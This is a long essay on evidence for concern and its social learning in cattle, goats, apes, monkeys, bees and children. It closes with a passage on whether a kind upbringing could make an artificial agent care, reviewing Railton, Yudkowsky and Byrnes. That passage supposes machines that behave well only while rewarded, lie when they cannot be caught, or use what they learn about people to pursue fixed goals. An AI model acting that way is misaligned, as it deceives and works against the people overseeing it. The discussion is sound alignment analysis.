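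Hamilton's model fits Galton's cattle in Damaraland less well. Lions usually attack from outside the herd, as Hamilton admitted, so he had to imagine one hidden in long grass with cattle feeding all round it. Science 2.0's *wd hamilton selfish herds and other biological oddities* criticizes him, with some justification, for ignoring the parts of Galton's account that did not suit him. Galton's cattle also protected one another by keeping watch, and a lion had reason to fear cattle that turned on it. An ox that joins a herd because more animals are keeping watch does not make its companions less safe, and may make them safer.

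But neither explanation needs an ox to care about the others, only to notice where they are and whether they are alarmed.

### Companions, licking and fear

Galton thought an ox took little interest in any particular herdmate. Fielding, Silk and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial and temporal variation in proximity networks of commercial dairy cattle*, obtained complete records from 585 cows in nine groups on seven farms in Cornwall. For about a week, each cow wore a collar that detected other collars within roughly a metre and a half. On average, only 7.5 percent of the cows in a group had a clearly favoured companion with whom they spent more than 21 minutes a day. Most cows divided their time among the others much as they would have by chance.

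The study may have missed some friendships. The collars worked poorly when cows stood side by side facing the same way, and a quarter of the collared cows dropped out of the analysis, mostly because of faulty devices. Farmers also kept moving cows in and out of most groups, and even the one group with no changes included cows from several farms that had not grown up together. *Socializing AI*, a 2025 review, describes stable "affinity pairs" in cattle, and fourteen of the pairs in Cornwall spent more than half their time together. A cow in such a pair prefers one companion to another, but this is a preference about her own company, which she could have without caring how her companion fares.

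Cows lick one another, mostly on the head and neck. In *Social Licking in Pregnant Dairy Heifers*, Tresoldi, Weary and colleagues (2015) found that young cows did this four times as often indoors as at pasture, and more often with animals they were usually near. In both places, licking made up only about a tenth of the recorded social interactions, and the rest were aggressive.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Herd community* reports that researchers saw cows lick one another more when the herd was at ease than when it was upset, the opposite of what we would expect if they licked to give comfort. The same researchers found that older cows licked more of their herdmates, and suggested that these cows act as peacemakers. That is possible, but older cows have also had longer to get to know the rest of the herd. Cows tend to lick those that have licked them, so licking may be a friendly exchange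 or just a convenient way to get groomed.

Fear passes between cattle by smell as well as by sight. In 1998 Alain Boissy and colleagues reported that heifers were more hesitant in a frightening situation if they could smell urine from a stressed heifer. This shows sensitivity to others, and may be emotional contagion. But a heifer could also treat the smell as a sign of danger, as she might treat the smell of a wolf, without sharing the other heifer's feelings.

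In 1997, Alain Boissy and Pierre Le Neindre found that heifers called, struggled and had faster heart rates when researchers took their companions away, but calmed down when the companions returned. Krista McLennan later found that cows had lower heart rates when penned with a preferred partner than with a less familiar cow. So the presence of a companion comforts a cow, and it may matter which companion it is. But these findings do not show that the companion is trying to comfort her, since even an object such as a blanket can comfort a child.

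### Cows with calves

The best evidence of concern in cattle is the behavior of a cow with a new calf. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty*, Galton reports that when a cow calved by the wayside, the caravan would sometimes leave her behind for a time. Lions never seized her, although footprints showed that predators had surrounded her. Galton attributes her survival to how restlessly she watched over her young. He doesn't remark on how unusual it was for her to stay behind, since these cattle panicked at a moment's separation from the herd. She stayed because her calf could not walk yet, so whatever she felt for it was evidently stronger than her fear of separation.

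Cows bond with their calves quickly. In an experiment published in 1977, five minutes of contact just after birth was enough for most cows to accept their own calf again after hours apart. Dairy farmers often separate the two within a day, and cows call more after the separation if they have spent longer with their calves. *Early-Life Dam-Calf Contact and Grazing Experience Influence Post-Weaning Behavior and Herbage Selection* found that calves reared without their mothers licked other calves more, perhaps because the calves reared with their mothers had bonded with them instead of with other calves.

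A cow that calls for her missing calf may want it back for her own comfort. Guarding it from lions is harder to explain that way, since she could have had the herd's company by leaving. But she may just have an overpowering urge to stay near the calf and charge at whatever approaches it, with no idea of its welfare. Even if she does care about her own calf's welfare, she may not care about that of other calves. Nielsen and Skov (2026), who followed a free-ranging herd for a year, report that cattle leave groups of calves with adult "babysitters". These cows do not feed the calves, and their presence might help the calves whether or not that is why the cows stay.

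### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a helping test or a prosocial choice test in cattle, so the lack of evidence that cows help one another is not evidence that they don't. Such a test should be feasible, since pigs have learned to open doors for trapped group mates.

Goats are the closest relatives of cattle to have been given a food-giving test. In *Do goats exhibit prosocial motivation?*, Pahl, Rault and colleagues (2025) gave twelve dwarf goats a kind of see-saw. A goat that climbed onto a platform at one end lowered a food dispenser at the other, where a partner could eat. Ten of the goats learned to use the platform without training. The researchers called a visit selfish if the goat headed for the food within five seconds of getting off, and prosocial if it did not. They counted 1,044 selfish visits and 537 prosocial ones.

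The label "prosocial" is too broad, because it covers a goat that climbs onto a platform for fun and then wanders off, having done nothing for its partner's sake. By this measure, the goats were least selfish when the dispenser was empty, presumably because they had less reason to run to the bowl. Their estimated chance of acting selfishly was 47 percent with no food, 59 percent in the first session with food and 74 percent in the second.

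The goats used the platform more often when it delivered food. They may have wanted to feed their partners, but they got the food themselves in about 13 percent of cases. The sessions without food also lacked the dispenser's light and noise, which made the apparatus less interesting. The researchers say they cannot separate these motives.

### Measuring consolation in apes

Chimpanzees that embrace the loser of a fight look much more concerned than any cow. Because chimpanzees touch one another all day, though, the embrace may have nothing to do with the fight. To check, researchers watch the loser for a fixed period after the fight, often ten minutes. They watch it again for just as long at about the same hour on another day, when it has not been fighting. They then record in which of the two periods a bystander made friendly contact sooner.

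Suppose researchers observe animals after 100 fights and pair each observation with a control period. Contact comes sooner after the fight in 40 pairs, sooner in the control period in 15, and at the same time in the other 45. They subtract 15 from 40 and divide by 100, which shows that the fights increased the tendency to make contact by 25 percentage points. If they had counted only contact after the fights, they would have mistaken some ordinary friendliness for consolation.

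Consolation passes this test in several captive groups of both chimpanzees and bonobos. In 2025, Jake Brooker and colleagues compared 90 apes in sanctuaries in Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo and found the two species about equally likely to comfort others, although people often assume that bonobos are kinder. Within each species, some individuals were a good deal more likely to offer comfort than others.

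Comparison with the control period shows that the fight leads to the contact, but not why. *Pain*, a 2023 review, notes that consolation "may serve functions other than reducing distress", and findings in chimpanzees conflict even on whether it reduces distress. At Chester Zoo, Orlaith Fraser and colleagues found in 2008 that victims scratched and groomed themselves less after a bystander had made contact, which suggests they were less tense. Sonja Koski and Elisabeth Sterck had looked for the same effect at Arnhem without finding it. They later reported that bystanders who made contact were less likely to become the next target, so some of the Arnhem chimpanzees may have been protecting themselves.

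Even if one animal reliably calmed another, that would not prove it was concerned for the other. *Pain* describes zebrafish that saw an injured companion in distress and stayed near it, which reduced its distress. Few people would infer that the zebrafish meant to help.

Bonobos provide better evidence against a selfish motive. In 2013 Zanna Clay and Frans de Waal reported on 36 bonobos at a sanctuary near Kinshasa and found no convincing sign that bystanders comforted others to protect themselves. Bonobos comforted relatives and friends more than others, and juveniles did it more than adults. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* suggests that consolation may need the mental processes used to take another's perspective. Those should improve with age, so the finding about juveniles fits poorly with this suggestion.

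In a companion study, Clay and de Waal found that the young bonobos that recovered fastest from their own upsets were the most likely to comfort others. This counts against the explanation that they approach victims because they are upset themselves and want a hug, since the most easily upset bonobos would then console most. The finding is probably the best observational evidence for sympathetic concern in apes, but it is a correlation. A confident, sociable youngster might recover quickly and also approach others more often, whether or not they are in distress.

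### Orphans and peacemakers

Adopting an orphan requires much more effort than an embrace. In 2010 Christophe Boesch and colleagues described 18 adoptions of orphans among wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Males adopted half of the orphans, and only one of these males was the father. Some adults looked after an orphan for years. Boesch and his colleagues contrasted these adoptions with the claim, based on experiments by Silk and colleagues, that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members.

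The contrast is partly fair, since a chimpanzee that doesn't send a neighbour a piece of banana might still look after a motherless infant. But adopters may also gain an ally, and a strong response to infants could lead to adoption whenever an infant has nobody else to follow. The number of orphans that were not adopted also matters. Eighteen adoptions among twenty orphans would suggest that adults are generally ready to help, but if there were hundreds of orphans, the same number would suggest that a few adults are unusual.

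Nahoko Tokuyama and colleagues reported in 2021 that two wild female bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had adopted infants that appeared to come from other groups. Neither kinship nor the hope of favours from the infants' families is likely to explain the adoptions.

Some apes and monkeys also break up fights without taking sides. In 2012 Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues described a captive chimpanzee group in which the two top-ranking males did this often. The group had become unsettled after new females arrived and two males swapped ranks. In three other groups such interventions were rare, but more common when relations were unstable. The researchers suggested that the behavior might reflect "community concern".

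A top-ranking male has plenty to lose from disorder, so he may police fights impartially out of self-interest. The rest of the group does seem to benefit. When Jessica Flack and colleagues temporarily removed the males that policed fights in a large group of pigtailed macaques, the remaining monkeys fought more and played and groomed with fewer partners. But this benefit doesn't show whether a male intervenes for the group's sake or his own.

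### Killing neighbours and infants

Chimpanzees sometimes kill outsiders. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and found 152 killings, of which researchers had seen 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. About two-thirds of the victims came from a different community from their attackers. The attackers were nearly all male and typically outnumbered the victim by eight to one. The study found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities.

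Chimpanzees can kill former companions. At Gombe in Tanzania, a community split in the early 1970s, and over the next few years the males of the larger group hunted down and killed the males of the smaller one, with whom they had once travelled and groomed. If the attackers had cared about these companions for their companions' own sake, they stopped caring after the split. This doesn't prove that they never cared, since people have also turned on neighbours they had known for years. It does suggest that whatever keeps chimpanzees from killing one another depends heavily on belonging to the same group.

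Belonging to a group does not always protect an animal from attack by other members. In the mid-1970s, a female chimpanzee at Gombe called Passion and her daughter Pom seized and ate several infants of their own community. In many other primates, males that take over a group kill the infants there, and the mothers then become fertile again sooner.

Chimpanzees at Taï have also killed neighbours, so neither the adoptions nor the killings alone define their character. A chimpanzee could care a great deal about an orphan in its own group and not at all about one in a neighbouring group. Bonobos seem to distinguish less sharply between their own group and others. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported in 2023 that bonobos from two neighbouring communities groomed each other and shared food, though bonobos are also selective about whom they favour.

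### What observers choose to see

Long-term records like those from Taï and Gombe are better evidence than single stories, because people remember and repeat the stories that strike them. If the gorilla Binti Jua had walked past the unconscious boy, few people would now know her name. People who collect accounts of animals comforting a distressed companion rarely record the times when animals ignored one.

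Even organised projects can have this problem. Farm Sanctuary's *The Social Lives of Cows* recruited volunteers in June 2026 to watch a herd of rescued cattle by webcam and fill in a questionnaire whenever they saw "noteworthy" social behaviour. Farm Sanctuary told them it believed the cows' relationships were unlike anything in conventional research. Volunteers will probably record a cow lying down beside a sick herdmate but not one lying down somewhere else, so nobody can work out from their records whether the sick cow had more company than usual.

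Galton was looking for the origin of what he called the "slavish aptitudes" of human beings, and he concluded that cattle could not think for themselves. He may well have been right about them, but his theory made him unlikely to look hard for friendship in a herd.

Training does not stop observers' expectations from affecting how they score animals' social behavior. In 2014, Frank Tuyttens and colleagues showed veterinary students the same footage of pigs with different descriptions. The students scored the pigs as friendlier to one another when they believed the pigs had been bred for sociability.

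## Whether animals and children learn concern from others

Social animals grow up in groups, so a young animal might become more considerate by living among considerate elders. But it is not obvious what it would be learning. Suppose a boy's family takes soup to neighbours who are ill. He may learn only the behaviour, and take soup because his family does. He may learn what his family approves of, and take soup so that nobody thinks he is selfish. Or he may come to care about the neighbours and want them to get better.

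A boy might bring a neighbour soup out of habit, to win his family's approval, or because he cares about her. He would usually act the same way in each case, but his motive would show if she could not keep soup down. If he acted only from habit, he would bring soup anyway. If he wanted approval, he would bring whatever his family would praise. If he cared about her, he would try to find out what she could eat, even if nobody else would know.

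### Bees that learn from bees

Bumblebees can learn complex behaviour from one another without any sign of concern. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) describe a box with sugar solution under its lid. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and turn the lid. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and none opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily putting extra sugar under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 inexperienced bees learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a trained bee, without getting the extra sugar.

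All five had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. Observers often followed so closely that they made much the same movement, which Bridges and colleagues think could explain the learning without imitation.

The demonstrators opened the box for sugar, and the observers learned to do the same. Neither bee had to want the other to eat. A bee could learn a helpful act the same way. If opening a door freed a nestmate and also released sugar, a second bee could learn to open the door and still want only the sugar.

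### Monkeys that change their food

Social learning can also change what an animal prefers. Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten gave groups of wild vervet monkeys blue and pink corn, one colour of which tasted bitter (*Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, 2013). Each group learned to avoid the bitter colour. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without the bitterness. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of 27 infants at first ate only the colour their mothers preferred. All but one of the males that moved to a group eating the other colour switched to that colour.

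Psychologists call it informational conformity when an animal copies its neighbours because their behaviour is a good guide to what is safe, and normative conformity when it copies them because they treat conformists better. The males' switch could easily be informational, since a male that sees everyone in a new place avoiding pink corn has some reason to think the pink corn there is bad. He may also be copying particular animals rather than the majority. Canteloup, Hoppitt and van de Waal (2020), in *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, found that vervets learned from higher-ranked animals how to open a food box.

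Researchers could test why a male monkey switched to a new colour of corn by letting him feed where the others cannot see him. If he went back to his old colour, he had probably been eating the new one to fit in. In either case, the switch does not show that he had come to care more about how the other monkeys were faring.

One case looks more like learning what the group approves of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of zoo chimpanzees in which the females walk with their arms crossed, which slows them down. Of two females that joined the group, one soon took up the walk and later seemed better integrated than the other. The group may have rewarded her for conforming. But with only two animals, it is just as likely that the more sociable one both copied more and made friends more easily.

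### Rhesus monkeys in peaceable company

Making peace after a fight is closer to moral conduct than choosing which color of corn to eat. Stumptail macaques often reunite on friendly terms soon after a fight, and de Waal and Ren (1988) found in *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques* that they do so with all kinds of companions, not just close ones. Rhesus macaques rarely reconcile. De Waal and Johanowicz (1993) tested whether young rhesus monkeys would make peace more often if they lived with stumptails, in *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior through Social Experience*.

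Young rhesus monkeys and young stumptails lived together for five months, and then the researchers observed the rhesus monkeys with only their own species. Control monkeys of the same age and sex went through the same procedure without meeting any stumptails. Among the rhesus monkeys that had lived with stumptails, the proportion of fights that ended in reconciliation tripled. The increase was gradual and lasted after the two species were separated.

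The controls make it unlikely that the effect came simply from the monkeys growing up or getting used to the cages. It outlasted the stumptails' company, so the monkeys were not just responding to their friendly approaches. Grooming declined over the same period, so the monkeys had not become friendlier in every way.

But monkeys also have selfish reasons to reconcile. In 1993 Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer reported that long-tailed macaques reconciled far more often once the researchers had made each animal more valuable to its partner. A young rhesus monkey living among stumptails may learn that a former opponent will usually accept an approach, and so that approaching is worth the risk. If its rhesus companions have all learned this too, they will keep accepting one another's approaches after the stumptails leave. De Waal and Johanowicz therefore have good evidence that conciliatory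 behaviour can pass from one species to another, but not that the monkeys came to care more about their opponents.

### The baboons of Forest Troop

The best-known case in the wild is a baboon troop in Kenya called Forest Troop, described in Sapolsky and Share's *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (2004). Some of its males competed with another troop for scraps at a tourist lodge's rubbish pit, and these males were more aggressive than those that stayed away. Between 1983 and 1986, tuberculosis from infected meat killed all of these more aggressive males, who made up 46 percent of the troop's adult males, but no other member of the troop.

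Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, so newcomers gradually replaced the survivors. By 1993, every adult male had joined after the epidemic. Sapolsky and Share compared 10 of these later males with 19 males who lived in the troop before the epidemic and 31 from another troop.

The later males' overall rate of aggression was about the same, but they fought more with males close to them in rank and less often turned on females or males far below them. They also groomed females more than males in the other troop did. Low-ranking males no longer had the raised levels of stress hormones that their predecessors had before the epidemic.

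To find out how this way of life had persisted, the researchers studied five newcomers to Forest Troop and 12 to the comparison groups. The five attacked and displaced females as often as newcomers did elsewhere, which suggests that Forest Troop had not simply drawn calmer males. The residents do not seem to have trained them either, since females were no friendlier in the 20 minutes after a newcomer had behaved well, and no less friendly after he had been aggressive. It also seems unlikely that the males were calmer because they had more females and so less to fight over. Forest Troop had about two adult females for every male, but in published studies of five other troops with at least as many females per male, the males behaved more like those in the comparison groups.

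The females treated the newcomers differently from the start. They groomed them sooner and sat closer to them than females elsewhere did, although the newcomers were still aggressive. Sapolsky and Share concluded that the newcomers either watched how the resident males behaved or relaxed because they lived among friendly females and few aggressive males.

This is good evidence that a gentler way of behaving can outlast the animals that started it, although it comes from one troop and very few newcomers. There is little sign that the baboons had learned what the group approved of, since the residents did not seem to reward good behaviour or punish bad. Nor is there direct evidence of concern, because a male that stops attacking females may just be less tense.

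Monkeys also learn dominance from others. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary on the baboon study, explains how a young female macaque or baboon inherits her mother's rank. When she screams during a squabble, her mother and sisters help her against some opponents but not others, and so she learns which monkeys she can dominate.

### Generous and less generous chimpanzees

In 2021 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that neighbouring groups of sanctuary chimpanzees differed in how readily their members gave something up to provide treats for one another. The more tolerant groups were more generous. These differences make it risky to draw conclusions about chimpanzees in general from one group, but they do not show that the members learned generosity from one another. A group may be more generous because it contains more close friends or a less domineering male. It would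 help to know whether a chimpanzee that moved from a stingy group to a generous one became more generous.

Some evidence suggests that generosity can spread. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and seven-year-old children, but not five-year-olds, made more prosocial choices after others had made such choices towards them. A group could remain generous if each member treated the others as they had treated it, even if none of them learned that generosity was right.

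### Helping before much teaching

Children start to help before anyone has had time to teach them much about it. According to *Social status and prenatal testosterone exposure assessed via second-to-fourth digit ratio*, 14-month-olds will hand an adult an object the adult can't reach. Warneken (2015), in *Precocious Prosociality*, argues that young children's helping is flexible and rests on both a prosocial motive and an ability to work out what others are doing. The motive may even come before much of the understanding, since 14-month-olds still offer crackers to an adult who has shown that she prefers broccoli.

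Early helping suggests that children don't need years of moral instruction before they help anyone, but they may still learn something about helping in their first year. Among the San of the Kalahari, for example, parents encourage eight-month-olds when they give things to others. And a toddler who hands an adult a dropped peg may be enjoying a game with the adult rather than thinking of the adult's good.

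### Sharing at a cost

Willingness to give things up for others develops more slowly in children, and local custom clearly affects it. House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, studied 326 children and 120 adults in six societies. In all six, children became less willing to share at their own expense as they approached middle childhood. In *I Should but I Won't*, young children thought that others ought to share stickers fairly but did not do so themselves, which suggests that ignorance of the rule isn't the reason.

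In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2019), House, Kanngiesser and colleagues tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent stranger of about the same age. About 54 percent of American adults shared, compared with 20 percent of Shuar adults in Ecuador and 20 percent of Hadza adults in Tanzania. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and reliably resembled them from about ten.

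Before choosing, some children watched a video in which a local adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong. Others heard the reverse or, in a neutral video, that both choices were fine. Compared with the neutral video, the generous one multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish one cut them by nearly two-thirds. If 30 percent of children would share after the neutral video, about 65 percent would share after the generous one and 14 percent after the selfish one. The generous message had a reliable effect from about age six or seven.

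The children were clearly responding to what an adult approved of. A short video is much less likely to have changed how much they cared about a stranger, especially since a different video could make them meaner. Some may only have been trying to please the experimenter.

Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a slideshow of an imaginary neighbourhood where people were either considerate or antisocial. The slides did not show anyone giving anything away. The more considerate the children thought people there were, the more they gave to a child from that neighbourhood. The norms of the children's own neighbourhoods better predicted whether they later helped the researchers with a task than those of the imaginary one did. The children may have inferred a local custom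 from the slides and followed it, but they may also have thought that a child from an antisocial neighbourhood deserved less.

Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers who live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. When adults were asked how they had learned to share with their own people, 63 percent of the Bandongo described being told, while 77 percent of the BaYaka described watching or imitating others. The researchers also gave 179 children and adults a choice between keeping two sweets and giving one away, and concluded that children acquire the sharing norms by middle childhood.

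The interviews are more convincing than this conclusion. The researchers estimated that 42 percent would share before learning any norm, compared with 36 to 45 percent of adults, so the game showed little change that learning could explain. Their estimates of the age at which learning was complete averaged 11.5 to 13.3 years, but each ranged from about five or six to at least 18.

Participants also gave different reasons for sharing. A BaYaka girl said that she and the Bandongo loved one another and were family. A Bandongo boy shared with the BaYaka "because they could help me one day". A Bandongo woman remembered her father telling her off for eating a whole meal herself. She then realised that nobody would share with her if she didn't share with them. She had learned to share and that her father approved of it, but the reason she gave was her own interest.

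### Creating concern, or widening and directing it

A study can show that animals or children acquire concern from others only if the learners lack it at the start, and none of these studies meets that condition. The bees already liked sugar and tended to follow other bees, and there is no sign that they acquired a new motive. The vervets already cared about food and were ready to follow the locals in what to eat. Rhesus monkeys occasionally make peace even without exposure to stumptails, so the young ones did more of something their species already does.

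The baboons seem to have brought with them a disposition to behave differently in different company. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the same sort of conditional response explains why a kind upbringing works on children. Other animals may lack this disposition. Friendly grooming might calm a male baboon but have no effect on a male of a more solitary species.

There is better evidence that experience can widen the range of individuals an animal will help. Ben-Ami Bartal's rats already freed strangers of their own strain, and after living with a rat of another strain, they also freed strangers of that strain. If they acted out of concern, living together extended that concern too. Norms can direct a child's willingness to give by teaching the child how much to share and with whom. They can also restrict it, as the norm in the selfish video did.

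People may also be able to strengthen concern for others. Schroeder and colleagues describe a mentoring programme that made children in middle childhood more prosocial than a control group, apparently partly because they became attached to a kind mentor. The difference was still there two years later, which would be surprising if the children had only been fitting in with the mentor. But the children had presumably cared about somebody before they met the mentor, so the result doesn't show that mentoring can create concern where there was none.

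It is harder to rule out that other people create concern in the first year of life. Every infant who hands over a dropped peg has already had months of care, and it would be unethical to withhold that care as an experiment. Even if infants need affection to develop concern, that would not show that affection is enough. Similarly, babies learn to talk only if people talk to them, but hearing people talk does not teach a kitten to speak.

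## The argument over raising an artificial agent in good company

Some people hope that a machine could come to care about others as a child does, by growing up among them and learning from them. Nobody can write down everything a considerate person knows, yet most children become fairly considerate without such instructions. If a machine could learn this way, its designers would not have to define kindness before building it. Young rhesus monkeys and male baboons became more peaceable in gentler company, but they were already social animals, and a machine might not start out with any social tendencies.

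### Learning ethics as children learn language

The philosopher Peter Railton makes perhaps the strongest case for the proposal in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He asks how a machine could learn to notice ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or a broken promise, and respond to them properly. He doubts that programmers could write rules for this, because philosophers disagree about the basic principles, and even with an agreed principle against harm, a machine would still have to work out what counts as harm in a particular case.

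Railton compares ethics with language. Infants hear a huge amount of speech and keep predicting what comes next, and computer programs have picked up much of the structure of language from text in a similar way. This challenges the older view, held by many researchers, that children must be born with a grammar because adults teach them so little of it. Railton suggests that a learner could likewise pick up ethical distinctions by watching how people treat one another.

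On his account, an infant starts with curiosity and a readiness to trust. If she waited for proof that her eyes and her parents were reliable, she would never learn anything. So she trusts first and becomes more selective with experience. She also needs to predict the people around her, and having some idea of what they want and believe helps her do this. She may at first assume that they are like her, but this leads to mistakes, and she gradually learns to represent their wants separately from her own.

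Toddlers' willingness to help strangers suggests that young children are ready to cooperate. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, so they are not simply absorbing the opinions of adults around them.

Railton also polled his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one version, you can save them by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60 and 70 percent of the students said you should not beckon. In another version, you can wave the five off the track, but another man will see you, step onto the track and die. Between 70 and 90 percent said you should wave. Most said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it,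 using a model of character learned from ordinary life.

The polls are informal, as he says, but the inference is plausible, and a machine might learn such a model too. A con man would need the same model, though, to know which acts would make the widower stop trusting him.

### From predicting others to giving them weight

Railton thinks a machine could work out what others want and "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals when deciding what to do, without needing human feelings. Prediction explains how it might learn what others want, but not why it would give those wants any weight.

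Railton's explanation is that agents benefit from cooperating. Agents that cooperate first and then reciprocate can spread through a population and hold out against opportunists. Self-driving cars that shared their driving data would learn to drive safely sooner than cars that each used their data to gain an advantage. Railton thinks that even superintelligent machines should see that people are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". But this argument gives a machine a reason to cooperate only while it has something to gain, and a very capable machine might not need people's help with anything.

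He also argues that regard for others may be hard to separate from general intelligence. Psychopaths tend to have poor attention and impulse control, and to be bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others. Cunning, manipulative people can do very well, but he knows of no human community in which most people behave like them. This is suggestive, but a single fault in a human brain might damage both foresight and sympathy, and a machine might not have that common weakness.

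Railton wants machines to start with curiosity and a default readiness to trust or cooperate. He therefore agrees with his opponents that a learner needs some suitable dispositions from the beginning, and he does not claim that good company is enough.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most of the difficulty lies in supplying those dispositions. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), he describes a science-fiction story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing is a similar lever, which works on children because of machinery that evolution has given them.

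His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A response that depends on circumstances takes more machinery than the same response without the condition. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything required to grow fur, plus a way to sense cold and connect it to the fur.
2. Children's tendency to return kindness for kindness is a conditional response, which evolved in human groups.
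3. A machine would have this response only if its designers gave it one.
4. A kind upbringing will therefore not make a machine kind unless its designers have already solved a problem harder than making it kind unconditionally.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise by pointing out that children don't just copy what surrounds them. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without proper grammar end up speaking a grammatical language. Soviet schools and posters failed to turn children into selfless workers, and many abused children become decent adults.

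He also imagines a machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If loving parents raised it, he says, it would still want only paperclips. It would presumably learn a lot about its parents, but would use that knowledge to make more paperclips.

The point about fur is sound, but it may not apply as well to learning. A program that can multiply any two numbers is shorter than a table of a million products, and a general ability to learn from company might likewise be simpler than a long list of kind responses. But something still has to determine how the learner uses what it learns, since a child and a machine built to make paperclips could learn exactly the same facts about what upsets their parents and act on them differently.

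The claim that designers must supply the response is less convincing today. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing it line by line, but developers now train large networks, which acquire many abilities that nobody wrote. His premise is easier to defend if it says that the response must come from either the designers or the training. The argument then still shows that kind treatment works only on a machine disposed to respond to it, but not that anybody has to understand that disposition beforehand. The paperclip example also assumes that the machine's goal is fixed before its upbringing starts, but a network might still be forming its goals while it learns from others.

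Unconditional kindness is not obviously easier to produce either. Developers have many examples of considerate behaviour but no definition of kindness that they could write into a program.

### Social instincts as a reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, tries to explain the machinery behind these instincts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that work like a reward function, so that eating when hungry is good and pain is bad. Some of these drives underlie compassion, friendship and spite. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's account "a remarkable synthesis". Its author had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specialised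 training signals into the brain.

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, applies this picture to a future machine that learns roughly as he thinks brains do. He proposes that suitable social instincts and life experience would together give the machine prosocial goals. Without the instincts, he argues, growing up in a loving family would not give the machine those goals, just as it would not give them to a rock.

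Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) describes two of the drives he has in mind. Under Sympathy Reward, a person's brain rewards her when she thinks a friend is happy and penalises her when she thinks the friend is suffering. Under Approval Reward, it rewards her when she thinks a friend thinks well of her. Both drives have hostile counterparts that apply to enemies, and he would leave those counterparts out of a machine.

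He also explains how a reward could produce a desire that is not about the reward. If a person is thinking about a friend's happiness just before her brain rewards her, the friend's happiness comes to seem good in itself. If the rewards stop, she will eventually lose the desire. So a machine with no social reward might behave well in a kind household, where good behaviour brought it other things it wanted, and then stop behaving well after it left.

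Byrnes expects something like this of any machine that keeps learning once it is out in the world. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour at home, but after years in a distant city the grown child may live quite differently. He still thinks childhood matters, since people from different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in an orphanage can do terrible damage. A machine might also do something irreversible before the effects of its upbringing wore off.

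Sympathy Reward alone would not make a machine considerate. It gives an agent a reason to relieve a friend's suffering, but also a reason to look away, as the trapped rat's cagemate did when the door to the dark area was open. It can lead someone to give others what she would like herself, as the lover of liquorice did. It would even favour drugging unhappy people against their will. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually keeps people from doing such things, because they come to take pride in being honest and respecting what others want. On this account, concern for others and respect for their wishes come from partly different drives, which fits the case of the mother who loved her son but threw away his application form.

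Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers whether pride would restrain a machine much more powerful than people. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a machine that could never get caught might not have that thought. He also notes, however, that some people care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character can't catch them. He remains worried, and he is also unsure how to make a machine sympathise with people but not with teddy bears.

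Byrnes's theory of the brain is still a hypothesis. It accounts for many familiar facts about compassion and pride, but he knew those facts when he devised it, so they support it less than a successful prediction would.

Even if Byrnes is right about the instincts, an upbringing in a human family might be too slow. He suggests a machine might learn a thousand times as fast as a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. Three thousand hours of conversation at human speed would take 125 days without a break, although several copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned. Developers who skipped the conversations would have a large advantage. Byrnes thinks a machine with the right instincts might learn mostly by watching people, perhaps on sped-up video.

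### Imitating people who care

Today's chatbots are large language models, which begin by learning to predict enormous quantities of human writing. In those texts people comfort one another, return favours and regret being cruel. A model that learns to continue such texts can pick up human responses without a copy of the human drives behind them. Such a model is certainly not a mind picked at random, and it may already tend to respond to kind treatment as a kind person would.

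Byrnes accepts part of this reply. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he says that machines that learn by imitating people are not ruthless by default, because most people are not ruthless.

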